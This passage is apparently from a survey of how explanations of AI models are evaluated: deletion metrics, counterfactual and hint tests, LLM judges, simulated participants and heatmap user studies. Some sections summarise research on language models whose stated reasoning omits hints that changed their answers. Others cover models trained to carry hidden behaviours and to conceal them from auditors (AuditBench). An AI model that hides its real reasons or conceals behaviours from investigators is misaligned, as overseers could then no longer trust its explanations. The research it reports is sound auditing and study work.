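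The VXAI framework by Dembinsky and colleagues helps with choosing metrics by ordering the 41 groups according to what each needs. The order runs from metrics that need only the explanation, to those that use the model's outputs and altered inputs, to those that require altered models and specially built data. Metrics that don't change the model, such as deletion, can score the explanation an officer sees. Randomisation, retraining and planted data score the explanation method under other conditions. A lender probably needs a few of these tests when it adopts a method, and the metrics that don't change the model whenever it updates the model. The framework doesn't show which metrics agree with one another, because the researchers catalogued metrics without running them.

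Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attributions. It covers the model and output, the definition of a feature, the reference point, and the method's assumptions and random variation. It also includes at least one randomisation test, one faithfulness metric and one stability metric. They illustrate the checklist with a credit-risk model that has 14 features. They report an infidelity of 0.012 but no stability metric, so their example doesn't meet their own checklist. They also give no score for random attributions, so a reader can't tell whether 0.012 is good.

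Combining the checklist with the pitfalls above, a report by the hypothetical lender might contain:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Removing the factors that SHAP scores highest lowers the estimate faster than removing others |
| Model and output | Version of the model, and whether the scores explain the probability or the flag |
| Features | Debts as one factor, rather than five columns of the file |
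| Removal | Averages of past applicants as the main test, zeros as a second |
| Cases | 1,000 applications drawn at random, including some with wrong flags |
| Floor | Random orders, and a fixed list with income and debts first |
| Checks on the method | Results with randomised weights and with a planted branch code that the model demonstrably uses |
| Known problems | Income and debts are correlated, so some altered files are unrealistic |
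| Code | The exact program, with every setting the lender tried |

The lender should choose the main settings before seeing any results and publish the scores from the other settings alongside the main ones. It should also compare methods on the same applications and give a confidence interval for the difference. Suppose SHAP's deletion area is 0.02 lower than LIME's on average, and the difference varies between applications with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 1,000 applications, the 95% interval runs from about 0.008 to 0.032, so SHAP's advantage is very unlikely to be due to chance. The advantage is also very small, and a test with people would be needed to show whether it helps officers understand the model better.

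## Benchmarks for explanations of language models

Suppose the lender switches to a language model, which reads an application and writes: "I flagged this application because the applicant missed three payments last year." A deletion test removes features in order of their scores, and this explanation contains no scores. Other self-explanations name nothing that a program could remove. "The income looks unstable", for example, might depend on twelve payslips and on what the model learned in training about steady incomes. Removing words from the application also leaves broken sentences, which may change the output.

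A researcher could remove sentences from a model's reasoning text and see whether the answer changes. This would show whether the answer depends on the text, but the text can affect the answer and still leave out the most important factor behind it. Researchers have therefore built benchmarks that test what an explanation allows someone to predict or find.

### Changing the input and checking the prediction

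A self-explanation usually implies something about cases other than the one it explains:

- Explanation: "I flagged this application because the applicant missed three payments last year."
- Implication: if the applicant had missed no payments, the model would probably not have flagged the application.

The lender can test the second line in four steps:

1. A reader sees the file, the flag and the explanation, and predicts what the model will do with a file that shows no missed payments.
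2. Someone changes the payment record and nothing else.
3. The model processes both versions, say 30 times each, because a language model can give different answers to the same input.
4. Someone compares the change in the model's behaviour with the reader's prediction.

Suppose the model flags the original file in 27 of 30 runs and the changed file in 25. The missed payments made little difference, so the explanation led the reader to a wrong prediction. If changing only the postcode cuts the flags to 4 in 30 runs, the lender has also found a factor the explanation left out.

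Counterfactual simulatability is forward simulation on altered inputs. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proposed it for language models in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* As in other forms of forward simulation, someone who always gives the most common answer can score well, so a benchmark should include enough changes to the input that alter the output. It should also compare readers who have the explanation with readers who have only the input and output.

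A true explanation can fail the test. If the applicant's debts alone would have led to a flag, removing the missed payments changes nothing, just as removing the payslip changed nothing when the bank statement showed the same low income. A vague explanation, such as "The overall profile was weak", implies so little that hardly any experiment could contradict it, so a benchmark should also count how often readers could make a prediction from the explanation.

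The result also depends on which changes the researcher tries. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions altered in seven ways. Without explanations, the volunteers were right 82% of the time when the change replaced a word such as "all" with "some", but only 36% when it overturned an assumption in the question. In the first case, they could mostly repeat GPT-4's original answer, so an explanation could add little.

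Overall accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% with explanations. It rose for five of the seven kinds of change, stayed level for one and fell for one, so the paper's claim that self-explanations "consistently improve" predictions is too strong when people make the predictions. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The volunteers always saw the explanation on their second look at a question, so looking again may account for part of both increases.

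### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), the largest use of the counterfactual test so far, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues studied whether tools that look inside a language model help explain its everyday odd behaviors. They first needed thousands of such behaviors with tested causes, so they automated the search.

In one case, the setting names "max" and "min" misled the model Gemma 3 27B when it described a short piece of code. In 26 of 30 responses, it wrote that the code would produce numbers from 2 to 9, when the real range was 2 to 11. It made this mistake in only 1 of 30 responses when the settings had the neutral names "a" and "b".

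To find such cases, the researchers collected 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 picked out unexpected behaviour, then edited each prompt in about 10 to 15 ways and measured how often the behaviour still occurred. A complete investigation cost about 2 dollars. Claude's written explanation of the behaviour might be wrong, so the researchers used only the measured results of the edits as ground truth.

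They used these to make claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". A claim counted as true if the edit had moved the rate by at least 50 points and as false if it had moved it by no more than 15. The false claims were plausible because Opus had selected each of those edits as worth trying.

A second language model then read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In the baseline condition it had only the conversation, while in the others it could also use one of three tools up to five times. A sparse autoencoder listed the internal features that were active at chosen words. An activation oracle, a model trained to interpret another model's internal activity, answered questions about a passage. A natural-language autoencoder described in prose the activity at each chosen word. The score is the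 chance that a true claim gets a higher probability than a false one, so guessing would score about 0.5.

| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

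No tool improved Gemini's predictions over reading the conversation alone, and two made them considerably worse. The table covers 1,294 claims about Gemma. The result was the same for a second target model, with more tool calls, and without the filters that removed vague or confounded claims. Karvonen also led the work on activation oracles, so a bias against the tools is unlikely.

The tools' output suggests a reason. The natural-language autoencoder explicitly linked the edited feature to the behaviour for only 3 of 479 true claims. It usually mentioned both, but someone who has read the conversation already knows that the word "max" is in the code and still needs to know whether it caused the mistake.

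Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody needs a tool for these questions, since anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see the result. Their benchmark is a proxy for questions that no edit can settle. For instance, in its reports on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and Claude Mythos 5 in 2026, Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for signs that a model recognised a test without mentioning it, and mostly presented the findings with caveats. If a tool fails on the questions that can be checked, that is a reason to be more cautious about its answers to the others, though it doesn't prove that those answers are wrong. All three tools also work from a model's activity, so methods that trace its connections might do better.

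### Hint tests of reasoning text

A simpler version of the counterfactual test adds one known influence to the prompt. The lender could add the line "The branch manager expects this one to be refused" to a set of applications and keep those where the line changes the model's decision. A faithful explanation of such a decision would have to mention the manager.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach for step-by-step reasoning in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added cues, such as a suggested answer, to the prompt, and the models' reasoning almost never mentioned them. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to models trained to reason at length before answering. Their reasoning still often left out a hint that had changed the answer.

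Counting only the omissions has a flaw, because a model that blamed the hint every time would get a perfect score. Karvonen and colleagues therefore included cases in which the model would have given the same answer without the hint. They used exam questions with a planted suggestion, and posts in which people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly, with the user's own opinion added. They then asked each model why it had given its answer. These are accounts written afterwards, by models that had not reasoned at length first. The table shows how often the account credited the hint:

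| Account written by | Exam: hint changed the answer | Exam: hint made no difference | Posts: hint changed the answer | Posts: hint made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 9% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 59% | 58% | 84% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-397B after training | 70% | 29% | 61% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, as an outside reader of Qwen3.5-397B's answers | 91% | 36% | 100% | 100% |

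The training used explanations from the automated investigations. It raised the share of posts in which the smaller Qwen model cited the user's opinion, where that opinion had made a difference, from 1% to 84%. This is a large improvement if only omissions are counted, but the model cited the opinion almost as often when it had made no difference, so its explanations were no more informative than before. Opus, as an outside observer, cited the user's opinion every time. Only the larger Qwen model learned to distinguish the cases on both tasks, and it still made many mistakes.

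Good results on hints may not carry over to other behaviour, particularly now that developers can train models to acknowledge hints. Karvonen and colleagues report that a training method in Hase and Potts (2026) improved results by 35 percentage points on hints but by only 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions. An influence that nobody planted is also harder to spot. When Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it always chose the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb*, which came first on the list, but its reasoning text gave the show's popularity as the reason. After the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in 4 of 30 responses.

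For the lender, this means testing influences that could plausibly affect its own decisions, such as the order of documents in the file or a remark in the officer's notes. It should report how often the explanation mentions each influence when it affected the decision and when it didn't.

### Finding a behaviour that someone planted

An auditor often doesn't know what to look for. To measure whether a tool helps an investigator find an unknown problem, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, give the investigator the tool, and record how often the investigator identifies the behaviour. In an early exercise by Marks and colleagues (2025), three of four teams of people found the hidden objective. People can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer, so later benchmarks use AI agents. The decision-theoretic audit of toxic-comment models also used AI agents, on a small scale.

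Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models for *AuditBench*. They chose 14 behaviours, ranging from habits of tone in most conversations to biases only on particular subjects. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on either example conversations or invented documents describing it. They then trained each model not to reveal its behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gave four models for each behaviour.

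The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it submitted ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them matched. The agent made 16 attempts with each tool on each of the 56 models.

| Tool, in addition to chat | Behaviour identified |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
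| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Fixing the first words of the answer, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

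The most useful tools only changed how the investigator prompted the model. Tools that used the model's internals helped on the easiest targets, which were trained on documents and then with the weaker concealment method. On those targets, the five internal tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stronger concealment training, they did slightly worse than chat alone. No tool added more than 2.1 points on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger concealment training.

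Some tools revealed evidence that the investigator agent failed to use, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw-text continuation without a helper, the agent never tried it. When given automated test summaries, it often pursued leads from them and missed behaviours that it would have found by chatting. In another case, sparse autoencoder features pointed directly at the planted behaviour, which concerned programming tasks, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for that behaviour.

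AuditBench shows why it isn't enough for a tool's developer to test only whether the right clue appears somewhere in the output, even though that is easy to check. The clue also has to stand out, and the investigator has to turn it into a hypothesis and test it. Haiku is a small model, so a more capable agent might close some of the gap between having the clue and using it. The benchmark doesn't test whether a human auditor would.

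### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

How a behaviour got into a model affects which tools find it. Raw-text continuation with a helper identified 86.6% of the behaviours in the easiest group, whose models had been trained on documents. A model recently trained on thousands of documents about one subject may reproduce them when it continues a text, so the tool may partly be recovering the training material. Natural behaviours come from the whole of a model's training, so there is no such set of documents to recover.

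Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of the model. Karvonen and colleagues add that a planted behaviour often shows up in a tool's output as a concept that is absent from the prompt, so an investigator can look for anything out of place. When the words "max" and "min" mislead a model, nothing is out of place, because those words are in the prompt along with everything else.

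Karvonen and colleagues contrast their result with evidence that internal tools clearly help with planted behaviours. The AuditBench results support a weaker contrast, since those tools helped on only some of its models. The two benchmarks also differ in their tasks. In AuditBench, an investigator must discover an unknown behaviour, while in the August study the behaviour and a possible cause are given, and the task is to judge the link between them. A tool could be good at the first task and useless for the second, whether or not the behaviour was planted. Isolating the effect of planting would require using the same task for planted and unplanted behaviours.

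A lender choosing an auditing tool should therefore give most weight to results on several kinds of planted fault, including ones that are hard to detect. If a tool finds faults only in models trained on documents, its success is weak evidence that it would find a postcode bias that a model learned from twenty years of loan records.

### Language models as judges of explanations

Many researchers now ask a language model to rate explanations on five-point scales like those people use. This is quick and cheap, but the ratings can look reasonable on average and still be wrong about the explanations that matter most.

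An, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Misleading*, compared such ratings with people's. They used 18 scam messages that a detector had correctly identified. GPT-5.2 wrote sound explanations of the danger and degraded ones that played it down, for instance by calling a demand for account details a routine security procedure. Some explanations cited the words that had most influenced the detector, and others had no access to that evidence. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and 28 people rated the explanations without knowing which were which. The average ratings for helpfulness were:

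| Explanation | People | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, with the detector's evidence | 4.27 | 4.89 | 5.00 |
| Sound, without it | 4.16 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Degraded, with the detector's evidence | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Degraded, without it | 2.68 | 3.89 | 4.22 |

The automated judges penalised degraded explanations that had evidence far more than people did, but rated those without evidence higher than people did. A lender that rejected every explanation that GPT-5.4 rated below 3 would have stopped all the degraded explanations with evidence and none of those without it.

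The reason for the high ratings is unclear. The judges also gave the degraded explanations without evidence 4.44 and 5.00 for connecting the message to the detector's warning, although an explanation that plays down the danger shouldn't make that connection. Perhaps some of those texts kept more of the warning than the researchers intended. But people gave the same texts 3.08, so they disagreed with the judges whatever the texts contained.

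Both people and judges gave degraded explanations fairly high marks for citing evidence. An and colleagues call this a "grounding illusion" and consider it stronger in the judges. But that rating covered only whether the explanation referred to specific details of the message, and these explanations did. The judges' illusion score was high mainly because they rated the same texts very low for helpfulness, which suggests that they had noticed the problem. The experiment is better evidence that raters should be asked separately whether an explanation cites evidence and whether it interprets that evidence correctly, since an explanation of a loan decision can quote the right salary and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

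The study used only nine messages for each kind of explanation. It measured opinions, so it doesn't show whether anyone would have fallen for a scam.

### Language models in place of participants

A language model can also do a study participant's task, such as predicting a model's output from an explanation. *ConSim* (2025), a method for testing concept-based explanations, uses GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 this way. The paper presents simulated users as an approximation that can justify a later study with people, and cites earlier work in which conclusions from simulated and real users tended to correlate.

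*Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) directly compared language models with human participants. In the study, 38 people identified iris flowers from their measurements with a LIME explanation, with similar flowers as examples, or with no explanation. The researchers also collected 38 sets of answers each from GPT-4o and a smaller model, Mistral. People's accuracy differed significantly between explanations and no explanation, but GPT-4o's did not, so a study with GPT-4o alone would have missed the effect. GPT-4o may not have needed an explanation to classify the flowers, because the iris measurements are a standard teaching dataset.

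GPT-4o's ratings did differ between having an explanation and having none, with far more statistical certainty than people's ratings. For understandability, the test statistic, which compares the differences between conditions with the variation within them, was 5,385 for GPT-4o and 23 for people. GPT-4o's value is probably so large because it gave nearly the same answer every time within each condition. Its 38 sets of answers also came from one model, so they can't count as 38 independent participants.

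Hong and Roth also gave their prediction task to language models. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and about 15 for a stronger one, compared with 2 for people. The comparison isn't exact, because the language models judged explanations from three models and the people judged only GPT-4's. The language models could also decline to make a prediction, so they may have improved partly by guessing more often when they had an explanation. On the questions that people also answered, a language model made the same yes-or-no prediction as the person only about 60% of the time. If both said "yes" half the time, they would agree on 50% by chance, and kappa would be 0.2.

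Outside research on explanations, Gröner and Chiou (2026) compared 30 people with GPT-4o in a test of how well software learns someone's preferred writing style (*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*). GPT-4o's texts and judgements showed hints of bias and a lack of depth that kept it from simulating people accurately. The people showed hints of bias too, and Gröner and Chiou present the work as a case study in method rather than a verdict on simulation.

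All of these simulations used models that are less capable than newer ones, but a more capable model won't necessarily be a better stand-in for people. If a model spots every false salary in a self-explanation but a tired loan officer misses some, simulations with that model would underestimate people's overreliance.

### What to check with people first

Before using a language model in place of its officers, the lender should have both do the same task with the same explanations, including some it knows are wrong, and should compare more than their average scores.

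| Comparison with people | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Order of the explanations | Officers do better with examples, and the language model does better with attributions |
| Size of the effect | An explanation changes officers' decisions but not the language model's |
| Individual cases | Agreement is hardly better than chance |
| Errors | The language model catches mistakes that officers accept, or accepts ones that they catch |

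Such partial checks can't rule out systematic bias. *This human study did not involve human subjects* contrasts them with calibration, which uses people's answers to statistically correct the simulated ones.

Suppose a language model rates the clarity of 1,000 explanations at the hypothetical lender, and the average is 4.1. The model and an officer both rate another 100 explanations, drawn at random from the same pool. The model's ratings average 4.0 and the officer's average 3.2. The model's average is 0.8 too high on these, so the corrected estimate for all the explanations is 4.1 − 0.8 = 3.3.

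The correction removes the average bias, but it may not save much work. Suppose officers' ratings have a standard deviation of 1.0, and treat the ratings as independent. The 100 officers' ratings alone would then give an average with a standard error of 0.10. If the language model's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.9 and its differences from the officers' have one of 0.6, the corrected estimate is more precise:

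standard error = √(0.6² ÷ 100 + 0.9² ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.07

If the language model often disagrees with officers about individual explanations, so that the differences have a standard deviation of 1.2, the standard error is 0.12. The lender would then have done better to use only the officers' 100 ratings. *This human study did not involve human subjects* points out that calibration may bring only modest gains when people's behaviour varies a lot. Calibration also requires the 100 explanations that officers rated to be a random sample of the same kind as the rest. If the lender changes the explanations, the task or the language model that judges them, it needs new ratings from officers.

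## What happens when several methods judge the same explanations

Suppose the lender has its officers rate three explanation methods, measures how well the officers work with each one, and runs a benchmark on all three. If the same method came first in every test, the lender could use only the cheapest test from then on. Several research teams have made similar comparisons, mostly with heatmaps, and the cheap tests have been poor substitutes for the expensive ones.

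### Three heatmap methods, rated, tested and scored

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared Grad-CAM, LIME and guided backpropagation. About 166 graduates in information and communication technology each saw heatmaps from only one method. The heatmaps explained the decisions of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, on photographs from 12 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large public collection.

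For each class, participants saw three photographs with their heatmaps and estimated what percentage of the class the classifier got right. They then predicted which of six more photographs it would classify correctly. At the end, they filled in the Explanation Satisfaction Scale and rated their trust.

| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the heatmaps (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
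| Trust in the classifier (1 to 5) | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Average error in estimating accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Metrics on which the method came first | 2 | 4 | 1 |

None of the ratings differed significantly between the groups. Participants with Grad-CAM estimated the classifier's accuracy significantly better than the other two groups, and they predicted its behavior on single photographs significantly better than the LIME group. Guided backpropagation, however, came first on four of the seven metrics. Ratings, ability tests and metrics would therefore have led to three different conclusions about which method to use.

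The study can't show whether any of the heatmaps helped, because no group worked without one. The error rates of 37% to 40% are "slightly better than chance", as Kares and colleagues describe them, only if chance means a coin toss. ResNet50 gets about three quarters of ImageNet's photographs right, so if the chosen photographs were typical, someone who answered "correct" every time would have been wrong only about a quarter of the time.

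Grad-CAM's lead may also come from how Kares and colleagues displayed the heatmaps. The photograph was clearly visible behind Grad-CAM's colours, faint behind LIME's, and absent from guided backpropagation's. They tried to compensate by putting the original photograph above every heatmap, but participants in the LIME and guided backpropagation groups still had to match the heatmap to the photograph in their heads.

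They suggest guided backpropagation for audits, where faithfulness matters most, but acknowledge that other studies favour Grad-CAM. This advice is risky because guided backpropagation failed the original randomisation test.

### Heatmaps with better scores and worse estimates

Kares and colleagues also checked whether people's estimates were better for classes whose heatmaps had better scores. They ran a separate analysis for each metric and each heatmap method, 21 in all, and found 12 significant links. Five were in the expected direction and seven in the opposite one:

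| Metric | Best method | Better scores went with better estimates | Better scores went with worse estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Grad-CAM | – | LIME |
| Deletion | Guided backpropagation | Guided backpropagation, LIME | – |
| Monotonicity (whether the output rises in line with the pixels' scores) | Guided backpropagation | – | Guided backpropagation |
| Sparseness | Grad-CAM | – | Guided backpropagation, LIME |
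| Entropy | Guided backpropagation | Guided backpropagation | Grad-CAM |
| Average sensitivity to small changes | LIME | – | Grad-CAM, LIME |
| Share of the heatmap inside the object's box | Guided backpropagation | Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation | – |

Some of these oddities probably come from the analysis. Sparseness and entropy both measure how concentrated a heatmap is, but they rank the three methods in opposite orders. Kares and colleagues treated low sparseness as good, but they took the metric from the Quantus toolkit, which calculates sparseness as a Gini index that is higher when fewer pixels hold most of the weight. If they used the metric unchanged, they interpreted the scores backwards. With the direction corrected, guided backpropagation would have scored best on five metrics, and seven of the 12 links would have been in the expected direction.

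A more general problem is that each metric had only 12 values per method, one for each class. The analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between classes, so it counted more than 50 people's estimates for the same class as separate evidence about that class's heatmaps. Suppose the classifier's accuracy on ostriches happened to be close to what people usually guess. Everyone's estimate for ostriches would be accurate, and any metric that happened to be high for the three ostrich heatmaps would appear to predict that accuracy.

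This makes elaborate interpretations premature. For example, participants' estimates were better where heatmaps changed more in response to small changes in the photograph. Kares and colleagues suggest that such heatmaps let people see how the explanation reacts, but participants never saw two slightly different versions of the same photograph.

The most encouraging metric was the share of the heatmap that fell inside a box around the object. The instructions may have contributed to this result, because Kares and colleagues had told participants that a heatmap centred on an animal's distinctive features suggests a classifier that works well. People who followed this advice would make good estimates wherever it held, but the study used only one classifier and one collection of photographs, so it can't show how widely the advice holds.

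### Changing only the faithfulness

Grad-CAM, LIME and guided backpropagation produce pictures that differ in colour, sharpness and many other ways, so a difference in people's performance could have many causes. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied only faithfulness. They showed 200 people curves that wandered up and down at random, with a peak or valley added somewhere on each curve that took up 15% of its length. A simulated AI put curves with an added peak in class A and those with an added valley in class B.

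A heatmap over the curve marked the region that had determined the class. One group saw it in the right place, while for the other three the researchers shifted it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped the true region. Participants practised on 20 curves, seeing the AI's answer after each one, and then predicted its answer for 20 more. Even a correctly placed heatmap didn't reveal the answer, because it showed where to look but not whether to look for a peak or a valley.

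| Overlap with the true region | Correct predictions (guessing gives 50%) | Participants who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Baer and colleagues see signs of a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70% overlap, below which the explanations stop helping and making them even less faithful changes little. They can't place the threshold more precisely because the comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Accuracy was 6.6 points lower at 85%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. The study would have needed about 160 people per group, three times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 6.6 points.

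A steady decline would fit the data as well as a threshold would. Accuracy fell by 6.6 points, then by 8.1, and then by only 1.9, but by then people were so close to guessing that they could hardly do worse. If there is a threshold, developers may waste their effort by raising faithfulness from 90% to 95%, but if the decline is steady, the increase would help some users.

The averages also don't show how much participants differed. With perfect heatmaps, 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the answers correctly, while many of the others stayed near 50%. With 70% or 55% overlap, nobody got more than 75%. Less faithful explanations seem to have reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse at it.

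Of the 23 who predicted well with perfect heatmaps, only 12 could name the rule. Nine described a different rule, such as the overall trend of the curve, and two reported no pattern. These 11 may have learned to recognise the shapes without being able to describe them. Someone who only has to predict the AI's next answer doesn't need to state the rule, but an auditor who reported the wrong one would mislead the report's readers.

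### When ratings follow understanding

Participants in the same experiment rated five statements about the explanations. Among people shown perfect heatmaps, those who gave higher ratings also tended to predict the AI's answers better (correlations between 0.28 and 0.43). In the other groups, most of the correlations were close to zero. At 55% overlap, 37% of people still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although their predictions were hardly better than guessing.

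Chance accounts for part of this pattern. If people guessed all 20 answers, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 11 points. The actual standard deviations were 13.1 points at 70% overlap and 12.5 at 55%, so most of the differences between people in those groups came from luck, which no rating could have tracked.

At 85% overlap, the standard deviation was 17.9 points, so people did differ in ability, but their ratings mostly didn't reflect it. However, with about 50 people per group, a correlation of 0.35 isn't reliably different from one of 0.05, and Baer and colleagues call these analyses exploratory. If the pattern holds up, it is a problem for surveys, because ratings would be informative only when the explanation was faithful, and people who use an explanation usually can't tell whether it is.

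### Earlier comparisons

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 members of the public whether a classifier had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw three similar photographs from the training data. The researchers then compared people's accuracy with three metrics of how well each heatmap matched a box around the object. The correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.22.

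Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, used forward simulation with 1,150 participants, who learned from heatmaps and then predicted the classifier's answers without them. The best heatmap method depended on the task. On pictures of huskies and wolves, where the classifier relied on the background, Grad-CAM raised participants' accuracy in the final test from 62.9% to 84.1%. Plain gradients were among the least useful methods there but among the best for telling two families of leaves apart. No method helped with two species of fox. The deletion metric didn't predict how useful the methods were, and those with better deletion scores were, if anything, slightly less useful.

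Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested whether a simplified task and ratings could stand in for real decisions. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of a meal's nutrients, and it was right 75% of the time. Its explanations were either photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the other, people judged the meals themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's answer and both kinds of explanation.

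| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified task: AI's answer predicted correctly | 64% | 64% |
| Simplified task: people who preferred this kind | 62% | 38% |
| Real decision: people who preferred this kind | 37% | 63% |
| Real decision: accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real decision: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Results from the simplified task did not indicate that showing similar meals would help people catch the AI's errors, and people's preferences reversed once they had to make the decisions themselves. Because the AI was right three quarters of the time, the two groups of decisions had almost the same overall accuracy. A company that relied on preference and overall accuracy would have chosen the ingredient lists, even though error recovery was 15 points lower with them. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got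 the same main results.

### The tests measure different things

The food experiments are the best evidence that tests disagree because they measure different things. Both experiments used nearly the same AI and explanations, and differed mainly in what people had to do. People have to study the explanation to do forward simulation properly, but they can make a decision without reading it. Participants in the simplified task found the ingredient lists more demanding. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people making real decisions avoided that effort and followed the AI instead.

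Another 11 people made the real decisions while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the explanations that showed similar meals, as most people had in the simplified task. Having to talk may have made them read the explanations more closely. The lender can use think-aloud sessions to find out whether officers misread a chart, but the sessions don't reliably show how closely officers will read it on a busy day.

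A test of faithfulness also doesn't measure whether the explanation contains what people need. Colin and colleagues point out that a heatmap shows which part of an image influenced the classifier but not which feature of that part mattered. A highlighted ear doesn't reveal whether the classifier responded to its pointed shape or its narrow base, and this may be why no heatmap helped with the foxes. It would also help explain why more than half of the people with perfect heatmaps in the curve experiment got fewer than 80% of the answers right. At the lender, an attribution that gives "employment" a high score could be just as unhelpful if the officer can't tell whether the problem is a short contract or a recent change of job.

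### The explanations differ too little

In the study by Kares and colleagues, Grad-CAM and LIME had deletion scores of 0.1273 and 0.1277, a difference too small to expect any effect on people's performance. Baer and colleagues made the differences in faithfulness large and found the link between faithfulness and understanding that earlier comparisons had missed. Even then, a 15-point difference in overlap at the top of the range was too small to give a clear result.

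But small differences can't explain every failure. Guided backpropagation's deletion score was about half that of the other two methods (lower is better), yet its users estimated accuracy less well than Grad-CAM's users did. In the husky task, some heatmap methods helped much more than others, but the deletion metric didn't identify the helpful ones.

### People can do the task without the explanation

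Most people can tell from the photograph alone that a bird labelled "lorikeet" is a different bird, whatever the heatmap highlights. Nguyen and colleagues tested for this by showing some people outlines of the most prominent object in each photograph, drawn by a program that ignores the classifier. On a mix of unaltered photographs and ones altered to fool the classifier, people judged the label correctly 72.1% of the time with the outlines, 72.6% with Grad-CAM heatmaps and 72.4% with no heatmap. On the unaltered photographs alone, heatmaps raised accuracy by up to four percentage points, but the outlines raised it too. When outlines that ignore the classifier help about as much as heatmaps that explain it, there is little difference in usefulness for a metric to predict.

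This reason fits photographs of everyday objects but not the other tasks. Most people don't know enough about dog breeds to check a classifier's labels, yet heatmaps didn't help them do it. In the husky and leaf tasks, participants did clearly better with several heatmap methods than with no explanation, but not with a placebo heatmap. Participants needed the explanations in those tasks, and the metric still didn't predict which ones would help.

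### The metric is poor

Nguyen and colleagues used box-based metrics, which measure plausibility, so the metrics' failure to predict performance is weak evidence about faithfulness. Deletion is closer to a test of faithfulness, but Colin and colleagues note that it favours methods that happen to remove pixels the same way the metric does.

In the curve experiment, the researchers knew the true region and set each heatmap's overlap with it, so metric error could not hide a link between faithfulness and people's scores. They found a link, which suggests that poor metrics contributed to the earlier failures to find one. This isn't proof, because the experiment also used larger differences in faithfulness and a task that people couldn't do by common sense. Even a perfect metric would not be enough to replace a user study. Among people with equally faithful heatmaps, scores had a standard deviation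 of 23.7 points, more than the 16.5 points that separated the most faithful condition from the least.

Other metrics may predict usefulness better. Colin and colleagues measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that heatmaps were less useful when the regions were more alike. They arrived at this measure while trying to explain results they already had from only three tasks, so someone would have to test it on new tasks before using it to choose between explanations.

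### The sample is small

The sample includes methods as well as people. Colin and colleagues had 1,150 participants but only six heatmap methods per task. With six data points, one per method, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, so a moderately good metric would probably have appeared to fail.

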